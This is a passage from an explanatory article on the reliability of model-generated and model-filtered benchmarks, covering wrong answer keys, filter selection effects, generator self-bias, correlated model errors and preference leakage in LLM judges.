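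A correctness filter keeps a question only if a model's answer matches the key, or if several models agree on the answer. This removes most questions based on a misread passage and many with two defensible answers. It also removes sound questions that the models can't answer, while keeping easy questions and questions with a wrong key that the models also choose.

In a quality filter, a model reads the whole item, often with its key and source passage, and judges whether the question is clear, relevant and complete. This removes garbled questions and those that refer to a missing excerpt. A well-written item with a wrong key can pass, since the model may rate it without solving it. Experts found faults in 5.5% of PubHealthBench's final questions. If that rate holds for every candidate that the model screen didn't flag, about 790 faulty questions got past it. Even if all 1,226 questions it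 flagged were faulty, the screen caught only about three fifths of the faults.

### How a filter changes the share of wrong keys

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items and gets 10% of the answer keys wrong. A filtering model matches the key on 80% of correctly keyed items and 20% of wrongly keyed ones.

| Items | Correct key | Wrong key | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items written | 900 | 100 | 10% |
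| Items the model misses | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| Items the model matches | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |

A difficulty filter keeps the middle row. It has removed 20 of the wrong keys, but it has removed 720 of the right ones, so the share of key errors triples. With $e$, $a$ and $m$ as in the score formula for answer keys, the share of wrong keys among the missed items is

$$e_{\text{miss}} = \frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

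A better filtering model increases the share of wrong keys further. If it matches 95% of the correct keys instead of 80%, 45 sound items remain beside the 80 faulty ones, so 64% of the items in the resulting test have wrong keys. A weak model that matches 30% of the correct keys raises the share only from 10% to 11%.

A correctness filter keeps only the items in the bottom row, where 2.7% of the keys are wrong. It discards 180 sound items that are hard for this model, and the 20 wrong keys it keeps match the model's answers.

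Running one filter after the other doesn't combine their advantages. Suppose a second model, with the same success rates and independent mistakes, filters the 260 difficult items for correctness. It keeps 144 sound items and 16 faulty ones, so 10% are faulty, the same share as in the original test. The makers have discarded 840 items without making the answer key more accurate. Real models tend to struggle with the same questions, so the second filter would probably discard even more of the sound, difficult items.

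### The Kaggle exam's missing easy questions

The effect on the Kaggle exam depends on how its organisers removed easy questions, which they did not document. If they dropped questions that a model answered correctly, the share of questions with wrong answer keys probably rose, because models usually match correct keys more often than wrong ones. The increase would have been slight if they used a small model answering from memory, but could have been large if they used a strong model given the Wikipedia passage.

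If GPT-3.5 rated the difficulty of its own questions instead, filtering by those ratings could have raised or lowered the benchmark's validity. The model might have rated questions as hard because they were obscure, though correctly keyed, or because none of the options quite fitted.

Knowing how many questions were discarded would at least limit how much filtering could have raised the error rate. A filter can't create wrong keys, so if it keeps a share $K$ of the questions, an initial error rate of $e$ can rise to at most $e/K$. Dropping a tenth of the questions could raise a 10% error rate to at most 11.1%, while dropping three quarters could raise it to 40%. Both $K$ and $e$ are unknown for the Kaggle exam, so these examples are not estimates of its error rate.

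### HellaSwag

A difficulty filter can also select distractors. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gives a solver the start of a scene and four continuations. The right one comes from the original human-written text, and a language model wrote the other three.

HellaSwag replaced *SWAG* (2018), a test built from video captions. *SWAG* combined four simple models of style, one of which looked at little more than the words in an ending, and kept the wrong endings that this combination couldn't tell from real ones. People scored 88% and the best models of the time scored under 60%, but Google's BERT soon passed 86%.

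Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in their paper *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT identified the correct endings. BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the start of the scene, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. The machine-written endings evidently had a recognisable style that the four simple models had missed.

For the new test, Zellers and colleagues used a better generator, OpenAI's first GPT, and a stronger filter, BERT-Large. They took scenes from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and used GPT to generate many candidate endings. They then split the items at random and trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced the generated endings that BERT easily identified. They repeated this with new splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.

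On the video captions, BERT ended up at 25.5%, about the level of guessing, but people scored only 60%. The filter had collected generated endings that BERT couldn't distinguish from the real ones. Some were absurd in ways BERT didn't detect, but others were sensible. Crowd workers therefore rated the endings over several rounds, and the researchers replaced generated ones that the workers found realistic, which raised human accuracy to 94%. On the finished test, which combined both sources, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%.

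Six years later, *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) audited the 10,042 questions in the validation set, the part that most developers use. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet examined every question with its answer key and judged that 21.1% had another option as good as the keyed one, 3.7% had the wrong key, and 4.1% had no plausible option. At least one wrong ending was nonsense in 84.5% of the questions.

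Chizhov and colleagues also ran ten models with the question text removed. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Since many of the repeated choices were wrong, they argue that memorised answers can't be the main explanation. Balepur and colleagues' options-only tests, in which HellaSwag showed the largest margin over the baseline, also suggest this. The filter had removed the clues that BERT could find in 2019, but later models found others.

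The 21.1% figure depends on one model's opinion and is hard to reconcile with the human scores. People matched the key on 95.7% of the validation set, but they would have matched it on about 89% at most if they had been choosing at random between two equally good endings on a fifth of the questions. Claude may have counted near-ties as ties, or people may have preferred the human-written ending because it read better. In earlier work cited by Chizhov and colleagues, Edwin Chen sampled 300 questions and estimated that 36% had some kind of error.

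Filtering the test for quality would skew it further towards WikiHow. In a first round of checks on grammar and sense, Claude rated only 4.9% of the questions as high quality. The rate was 2.0% for questions from video captions and 6.3% for those from WikiHow. Keeping only the high-quality questions would leave roughly 490, about 87% of them from WikiHow, compared with 68% in the full set. The filtered test would have cleaner language, but it would mostly measure whether a solver can continue a how-to article.

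### Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so a question-writing model can't have caused its faults, but models did filter the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes using six leading models for this. A question with an exact short answer went forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model succeeded, in case that was a lucky guess. Human reviewers then assessed the questions, but they didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan, Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that models' low scores on the exam are "partially by design".

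Many faulty questions got through, as expected from the selection calculation. FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature, using both human review and AI analysis, and rejected about 29% of them. According to The Decoder, it then released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with lower estimates, in which experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They report 25% with a single reviewer per question, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many experts must reject an answer before it counts as wrong. FutureHouse also measured something slightly different, since an expert can support an answer that conflicts with a published paper. Even on the makers' figure, a solver that always agreed with the experts would score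 only about 82% in biology, chemistry and health.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and a second group of experts decided the outcome. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. For some of the revised questions, the answer key was right and only the worked solution needed correcting.

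The revisions raised scores by 8 to 12 percentage points. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. But the seven models in the main comparison stayed in the same order on the whole test, so the faults had lowered all their scores without much effect on the ranking. Models also proposed some of the repairs, and although experts made the final decisions, the new answer keys may still favour answers that models tend to give.

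Filtering an exam's questions with models raises the share that are faulty, and selecting the ones a model gets wrong raises it further. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts examined 98 of the exam's physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had missed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of the misses to the question or its answer key, four to the grading program, and eight to the model.

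None of these audits shows how many of the faults are due to the original filter. That would require also checking a sample of the questions it rejected. Very hard questions are also difficult to key correctly, so some of the excess faults would probably exist without any filter.

### Unfairness to the filtering model

Suppose three solvers each answer 80% of a set of sound questions correctly. The test makers use the first as a difficulty filter and keep only the questions it misses. If it gives the same answers again, it scores zero. The second solver is unrelated to the first and still scores 80%. The third is a close relative of the first and repeats 70% of its mistakes, so it scores 30%. After filtering, the scores mostly measure how much each solver resembles the filter.

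Phang, Chen and colleagues tested this with 18 models and four existing benchmarks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Two of the benchmarks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and two test common sense. For each filter, they trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process on the rest. They then compared all 18 models on the remaining questions.

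When the questions were filtered using a model's own representations, that model almost always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The order of the other models changed too. On one of the sentence benchmarks, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. All the scores were then in a narrow range not far above chance, so a few questions could decide the order.

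Five crowd workers had labelled every question in both sentence benchmarks, and they also agreed less on the questions that the filters kept. Agreement was lower still with stronger filters. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The same thing seems to happen when people write questions to defeat a particular model. In the later rounds of ANLI, a benchmark written this way, the target was RoBERTa-Large, which then scored well below chance.

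HellaSwag looks like a counterexample, but its results don't show that the comparison between models was fair. BERT-Large was used to filter its endings and still got the highest model score, with OpenAI's GPT behind it at 41.7%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a test built to defeat BERT had apparently become difficult for every other model, which may be true. But BERT-Large was the strongest model they tested, so it could have lost a good part of its lead and still come first. Scores for the same models on unfiltered endings would have shown how much it lost.

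Correctness filters favour the filtering model instead, because they remove the questions that it gets wrong. A partial audit can have a similar effect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts checked only the Humanity's Last Exam questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and excluded the faulty ones. A question with a wrong answer key stayed in if GPT-5.6-Sol happened to match the key, even if another model was marked wrong because of it. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5 grew from a quarter of a point before the audit to three points after it, but with 116 questions left, a change of that size could be chance.

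### Making filters safer

Filtering against several models spreads the disadvantage among them. Phang and colleagues suggest using a diverse group of models for this reason, but warn that this would still select questions on which people disagree. Using more models can also increase the share of items with wrong keys. In the earlier example, if items are kept only when two models with independent mistakes both miss them, 36 sound items and 64 faulty ones remain. If both models always missed the same items, the faulty share would stay at 31%. A test maker who filters with more models has more reason to check the keys afterwards.

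Human checks are most productive after a difficulty filter, because wrong keys are concentrated in the items that remain. In the original example, experts who read the 260 remaining items would see 80 of the 100 wrong keys, compared with about 26 if they read 260 items chosen at random from the original 1,000. They would need to check thoroughly to identify the errors, and a reviewer with a five-minute limit often can't establish whether a specialist's answer is right.

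A correctness filter needs checks on items that look unproblematic. For example, after 21 models had taken the 380 multiple-choice questions in *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed 20 of the 31 questions that every model had answered correctly and 20 that at most three models had. Questions that models got "wrong" because the key was wrong should turn up among the 20 hardest, while questions on which every model made the same mistake as the key can only be among the 31.

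The makers can also publish the results from before filtering. If a solver scores $S_k$ on the kept items and $S_r$ on the removed ones, its score on everything the generator wrote is

$$S_{\text{all}} = K S_k + (1-K) S_r.$$

If a model ranks well on $S_{\text{all}}$ and badly on $S_k$, the filter may have lowered its rank, especially if it is the filtering model or a related model. Releasing the removed items, with the filtering model's answers, would let others calculate the same scores for models made after the test. Phang and colleagues add that nobody should use the filtering model to measure the finished test's difficulty, and that test makers should try the test on as wide a range of models as possible.

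## The advantage of the model that wrote the test

A generator can affect its own score in more ways than a filtering model can, because it chooses each question's subject, wording and keyed answer. Any of these choices may suit it better than they suit other solvers. Yuan and colleagues measured this advantage, which they call self-bias, in the same study that judged about 12% of generated mathematics keys to be wrong.

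### Measuring self-bias

A generator's raw score on its own test says little, since the test may be easy for everyone. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They do the same for a human-written test on the same subject, and subtract:

$$B(M) = \frac{S_{\text{own}}(M)}{\bar{S}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{S_{\text{human}}(M)}{\bar{S}_{\text{human}}}$$

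Here $S$ is the score of model $M$ and $\bar{S}$ is the reference average. Suppose a model scores 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, and 66% on a human-written test, where they average 60%. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.10. If its ratio on its own test had also been 1.10, it would have scored 77%, so writing the test gained it seven points. The other 11 points of the gap between 84% and 66% arise because its own test is easier.

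Dividing by the average doesn't completely remove the effect of difficulty. A strong solver that scores 90% where the reference models average 60% has a ratio of 1.5. If its own test is easy and the reference models average 90% on it, its ratio there can't exceed 1.11, so it would appear to have a self-bias of −0.39 or lower even if nothing were wrong with its test. Weak solvers would tend to show the opposite error.

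The formula also works for a solver that didn't write the test. Researchers could use it to check whether the Kaggle entrants' systems, which had trained on questions by GPT-3.5, shared some of the generator's advantage. They would need to run the same systems on a comparable human-written exam.

### Seven models take each other's tests

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests of mathematics and of language understanding, with 50 questions per topic area, such as algebra. They used MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-written comparisons. All seven models took every test and together served as the reference group. Mean self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, these values correspond to about seven and four percentage points.

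The figures for individual models are less reliable, because some models may have trained on the human-written questions. Compared with the other models, several did worse on most of the generated tests than on MATH or MMLU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues checked for this with ConStat, a statistical method that predicts a model's score on the human-written test from its scores on generated ones and flags models that do much better than predicted. It flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Prior exposure raises a model's ratio on the human-written test, which hides its self-bias and exaggerates the self-bias of unexposed models. But a flagged model might instead be good at something the generated tests leave out.

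The two averages don't have this problem. When the same seven models are both the solvers and the reference group, their ratios on any test average exactly 1. The mean self-bias is then the mean of the seven models' ratios on their own tests, minus 1, regardless of their scores on the human-written test. Contamination can therefore shift the measured bias from one model to another without changing the mean.

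### Wording, subject and wrong keys

A model may do better on a test it wrote because the wording is familiar, because the test covers subjects it is good at, or because the answer key contains errors that it repeats when it takes the test. To separate these causes, Yuan and colleagues built tests in which the model supplied only the wording, only the subjects, or only the answer key.

| Possible cause | Test used to isolate it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
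|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | human-written questions and keys, with the questions rephrased by the generator | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Choice of subject | the generator's questions, rephrased and keyed by o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong keys | human-written questions, keyed by the generator | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. That sum exceeds the self-bias it is supposed to explain by a third in mathematics and by about a fifth in language understanding, so the parts must overlap or contain errors. Still, wrong answer keys contribute nearly four times as much as the next largest cause in mathematics and seven times as much in language understanding.

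A short proof by Yuan and colleagues shows why a model tends to gain from its own keys. Suppose model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question with probability $p_i(y)$. If it writes the key and later answers the question, the two match with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. If model $j$ writes the key, they match with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)p_j(y)$. Averaged over $T$ models, the gain from using one's own key instead of the key of a randomly chosen model is

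$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y \bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2,$$

which can't be negative. For example, let one model choose A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and let another do the reverse. Each matches its own key 68% of the time and the other's 32% of the time. With a randomly chosen key writer the average is 50%, so self-keying gains 18 points, and it doesn't matter which answer is true. The result holds for the average and not for every model. A model that chooses A only 60% of the time matches its own key 52% of the time, but matches the key of a model that always chooses A 60% of the time.

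The split between the three causes has several weak points. The design called for people to rephrase the generated questions and mark the correct answers, but this was impractical across so many settings, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two of the seven generators, are also OpenAI models. If they share some of o3-mini's mistakes, part of the advantage attributed to the subject actually comes from wrong answer keys.

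The estimate for wrong keys may also be too high because it comes from human-written questions, which a generator may get wrong more often than questions it writes itself. MMLU-Pro is only partly human-written, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of its distractors. These problems make the exact shares doubtful, but they would have to be very large to change their order.

### When running a program supplies the key

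If wrong answer keys cause most of the advantage, the advantage should be small on tests whose keys are certain to be right. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models set each other questions about what a short program prints. Running the program gives the correct answer, but the model that writes the question still chooses the program and the distractors. The prompts encouraged each model to write questions that it could answer and its rivals could not.

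The models clearly did best on their own questions only after the researchers dropped every question that its writer had answered correctly 55% of the time or less. Five of the six models still had questions left. Four of those five did best on their own questions, and the fifth came close.

Some of this advantage comes from how the questions were selected, since removing the questions a model gets wrong raises its own score more than its rivals' scores. A benchmark maker who lets the generating model discard questions it can't answer would therefore give that model an advantage even if every answer in the key were correct.

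Without that step, the strengths of the model that wrote the questions seem to have had little effect on the overall ranking. Gould and colleagues ranked two stronger models using only questions from the four weaker ones. The order hardly changed when the stronger models also wrote questions.

### Writing and judging translations

A translation test has no answer key, so someone has to judge the translations. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, which have less training text, and all three translated every text into English. The models also wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara.

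Xu and colleagues define self-bias differently from Yuan and colleagues. They rank the three translations of each text, with 1 the best, and subtract a model's average rank on the other two models' benchmarks from its average rank on its own. A negative number means that the model favours itself. Each of the three models ranked itself first. When Claude wrote the texts and judged the translations, its average rank was 1.12. On the benchmarks of Gemini and GPT-4.1 it was 1.56 and 1.78, an average of 1.67, so Claude's self-bias was −0.55.

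| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts, with a separate program judging | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged translations of human-written texts | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and judged | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the effects of writing and judging compound. Claude's figures fit this, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves at least as much when they only judged as when they did both. The second row uses different texts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Writing alone had the smallest effect for all three models, and it is the condition closest to a multiple-choice test with a correct answer key.

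The measure has a flaw that may inflate all of these numbers. Suppose three models are equally good, two of them always rank themselves first, and the third is fair. The fair model gives itself an average rank of 2. The other two give it an average of 2.5, since each puts itself first and splits the remaining places evenly. The fair model's self-bias is therefore −0.5, even though it doesn't favour itself. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the other models may be biased too, and that human rankings would be a better baseline.

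### Repetitive texts

The prompts varied in topic, style and length, but each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. Some texts were barely usable. At least ten repeated four-word sequences appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini translated this text into a normal English sentence about using phones for "various other activities".

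That example suggests that a model may handle its own faulty text better than other models do, but the difference was small. The reported percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its own 89 repetitive texts, while GPT-4.1 removed it from eight of them and Claude from five.

A better test used the separate program as the judge and compared each model's 50 most alike texts with its 50 least alike. With the least alike texts, self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and went from −0.21 to 0.05 for Claude. Repetitive texts therefore seem to cause some of the bias. When the models also judged, choosing varied texts reduced Gemini's bias from −0.40 to −0.25, but it reduced Claude's less than before and hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

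Models may also avoid writing texts that they would translate poorly. Xu and colleagues asked three models for either a text alone or a text with a reference translation. The texts written with a reference translation were translated better, in both languages and for all three models. The largest change was in Gemini's Bemba texts, whose average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73.

Most of these effects are weaker in languages that the models write well. With English source texts, self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero. In a further trial with chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean, though GPT-4.1 still had a self-bias of about 0.2 in both. GPT-3.5 wrote the Kaggle exam in English, so repetitive text is unlikely to have given it much of an advantage there, and wrong answer keys are a likelier source.

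### BrainBench

BrainBench, a neuroscience test, is sometimes cited as a reason for optimism about generated questions. To make it, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*) took abstracts of recent papers and changed the findings, for instance by swapping "increases" and "decreases". The solver has to pick the original abstract over the altered one. Neuroscientists made 200 of these items and GPT-4 made another 100.

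On the items written by experts, 15 models averaged 81.4% and human neuroscientists 63.4%. Luo and colleagues report similar results on the items written by GPT-4, where the models also beat the humans in every branch of neuroscience. For eight of the 100 items, GPT-4's changes matched a human expert's word for word.

A later paper, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4's items because the gap between models and humans was smaller on them than on the experts' items. The models' difficulty rankings were also more alike on GPT-4's items, with an average correlation between two models of 0.83, compared with 0.75 on the experts' items.

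BrainBench is good evidence that a model can write usable items, but it is almost no evidence about self-bias, because GPT-4 didn't take the test. The design also removes the main cause of self-bias, since the correct answer is the published abstract and GPT-4 could not get the key wrong. People also checked the items it wrote. If a model found GPT-4's phrasing especially predictable, that would probably lower its score, because GPT-4 wrote text only in the wrong option and each model was scored as choosing the version it found more predictable.

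### Mixing several generators

Yuan and colleagues also propose a remedy, called Silencer, in which several generators write the test together. It has four steps.

1. **Pooled topics.** Each generator lists features that questions could vary in, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. It then sees every generator's list and merges the best entries into its own before it writes any questions. This makes it less likely to keep to subjects it is good at.

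2. **Cross-paraphrase.** For each question, a generator chosen at random rewrites the wording and keeps the meaning.

3. **Key calibration.** The generator that wrote each question sees all the generators' answers and reasons, and can revise its key.

4. **Weighted mixing.** The final test takes more questions from the generators whose tests seem less biased.

The fourth step needs an estimate of bias where there is no human-written test to compare with, so the mixed test itself serves as the standard. Let $x_{ij}$ be the relative score of model $i$ on the questions from generator $j$, and $w_j$ the weight of that generator. The weights start equal, and the score of model $i$ on the mixture is $\bar{x}_i = \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$. A program then sets each new weight in proportion to

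$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{corr}(x_{\cdot j}, \bar{x})\bigr) + \epsilon,$$

where the correlation shows how well the scores on generator $j$'s questions agree with the scores on the mixture, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The new weights change the mixture, so the program repeats the calculation until they settle.

For the full trial, Yuan and colleagues added a third subject, common sense, with HellaSwag as the comparison, and used two methods of generating questions. On average, the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The procedure used roughly 30% more tokens. The table shows how much each stage contributed with the stronger method, with self-bias first and the correlation second.

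| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 / 0.786 | 0.080 / 0.682 | 0.110 / 0.648 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 / 0.837 | 0.052 / 0.715 | 0.093 / 0.663 |
| With equal mixing | 0.022 / 0.922 | 0.008 / 0.795 | 0.018 / 0.783 |
| With weighted mixing | 0.014 / 0.939 | 0.001 / 0.834 | 0.005 / 0.815 |

Plain mixing accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias. Steps 1 to 3 remove only 15% to 36% of it, probably because key calibration corrects few of the wrong keys. In mathematics, cross-paraphrase alone reduced self-bias slightly more than key calibration, which is odd if wording is the smallest of the three causes. The weights are useful only with a good number of generators. They lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030 with three generators, and from 0.008 to 0.005 with seven.

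Lengthening the test does not reduce self-bias the way adding generators does. Self-bias under equal mixing stayed at 0.021 when the number of questions per topic area rose from 50 to 200, as one would expect of a systematic error.

### What mixing leaves behind

Mixing questions from several generators mostly works by diluting each one's advantage. Suppose a model gains $\delta$ in relative score on the questions it wrote and nothing on the others. In an equal mixture from $T$ generators, each generator then gains $\delta/T$ over a solver that wrote no questions.

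The reported self-bias is lower than this because the generators are also in the reference group, where they have the same gain. With 16 reference models, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\left(1 - \frac{T}{16}\right).$$

Before mixing, when $T = 1$, the self-bias in mathematics was 0.100, which gives a $\delta$ of about 0.107. The formula then predicts 0.029 for three generators and 0.009 for seven, close to the 0.031 and 0.008 that Yuan and colleagues found. But with seven generators, the advantage over a solver that wrote none of the questions would be $\delta/7$, or about 0.015, almost twice the reported 0.008. That is still small, but a developer whose model isn't among the generators should know about it.

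Faults that all the generators share are a more serious problem, because self-bias only measures differences between models. If all the models have the same probability of giving each answer, the gain from self-keying is zero, even when the most likely answer is false. Suppose seven generators all answer that Bernoulli's principle moves a shower curtain. Rewriting the question doesn't change the key, and calibration produces seven answers that agree with it. The item adds nothing to self-bias, but a physicist who prefers the vortex explanation is marked wrong.

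The weights could make this worse. A generator gets more weight the more it agrees with the mixture, so one that avoided a common mistake would count for less. This doesn't seem to have happened much in early trials on mathematics and language understanding, where a generator's weight correlated strongly (0.965) with how well its questions agreed with the human-written test. But people are most likely to want a generated test in subjects that have no human-written one, where nobody can make that check.

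Models that write questions can also all leave out the same part of a subject. Gould and colleagues raise this possibility for their own tournament, where the models could share a weakness that none of their questions test. A few questions from people who know the subject might reveal it, but adding more models of the same kind is unlikely to.

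## What happens when later models take the test

A model can benefit from the faults of a test that another model wrote. GPT-3.5 wrote the Kaggle exam in 2023, and nearly every model people would test today is newer and more accurate. These newer models can still share GPT-3.5's habits, probably for three reasons.

Both models may have learned from the same text. Developers train their models on much the same sources, including Wikipedia, public code and large web crawls, so those models can all learn a misconception that is common online.

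The newer model may also have trained on another model's output. In *OpenThoughts*, for example, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer questions for a set of 1.2 million examples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. They tried numerous ways of filtering out bad answers, but none significantly improved the trained model. A developer who skips filtering for this reason will pass on the first model's mistakes as well as its skills.

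Finally, the newer model may have been trained on similar questions. Kaggle entrants did this deliberately with their imitation items, and makers of general-purpose models do it too. NVIDIA's *OpenScience* is a set of generated multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning, intended to raise scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Such training can teach a model the patterns of generated answers as well as the science.

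### Questions about things that don't exist

When two models give the same answer, it's usually hard to tell whether the match comes from knowledge or from similar guesses. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, ruled out knowledge by using questions that have no true answer. One example is a question about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist.

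Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families each wrote 40 four-option questions in each of 17 college subjects, or 8,840 in total. For half of these, the model invented a concept and asked about it directly. For the other half, it wrote a textbook-style paragraph about an invented concept and then based a question on the paragraph. The model marked one option in each question as correct. All 13 models then answered the questions, with the options shuffled and without seeing the paragraphs. The scores leave out questions that a model refused to answer.

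| Who answered | Direct questions | Questions based on an invented paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| The researchers, on a sample of 340 | 35% | 55% |
| The 13 models, on all questions | 54% | 86% |
| The 13 models, on GPT-3.5's questions | 54% | 95% |

The last row is the most relevant to the Kaggle exam because GPT-3.5 also wrote that exam from passages, though the exam used real passages and an older version of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's paragraph-based questions were the most predictable of any model's. Every solver matched its answers at least 91% of the time, and some models from other companies matched them slightly more often than GPT-3.5 itself did.

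Clues in the options explain part of this. For most of the models that wrote questions, the answer marked correct was the longest option in over half of their paragraph-based questions, which probably helped the researchers too. But choosing the longest option would not produce 86%. Four GPT models also tended to agree with the marked answers when they answered in their own words without seeing the options, as judged by GPT-4o.

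The models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers, since web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the invented concepts. Most models from before ChatGPT scored at or barely above chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B agreed with the marked answers even before their developers trained them to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the main cause, but they didn't test this directly.

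These figures don't estimate $m$, the chance that a solver matches a wrong key, because a real question has a true answer, and a solver that has learned it can use it to reject the key. The figures are a better guide to obscure questions, about which the solver has learned nothing. A newer model may match GPT-3.5's key on many of those without having learned the fact.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

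Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for similar agreement on real questions, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options.

They found the same pattern in the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions with up to ten options. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. The question set matches MMLU-Pro in size and format, so GPT-4-Turbo probably wrote many of the wrong options.

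When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On MMLU, the fitted relationship implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Testers therefore can't assume that models are independent just because different companies sell them.

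There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose them more often than chance, but the study has no human comparison. Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem. If an MMLU question has a wrong key, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Accurate models miss few questions, so wrong keys account for a larger share of their misses. This could explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy.

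Kim and colleagues also took one model's answers as the key and rescored the other models against it. They call that model a judge, but it did the same job as a generator that writes an answer key. Models less accurate than the judge generally scored too high, especially if they came from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low.

### Judges that favour their own students

When answers are open-ended, another model often has to judge them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a bias that this introduces.

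They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the students. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $\bar{W}_i$ the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for a pair of models is

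$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear with every pair of models. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

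| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

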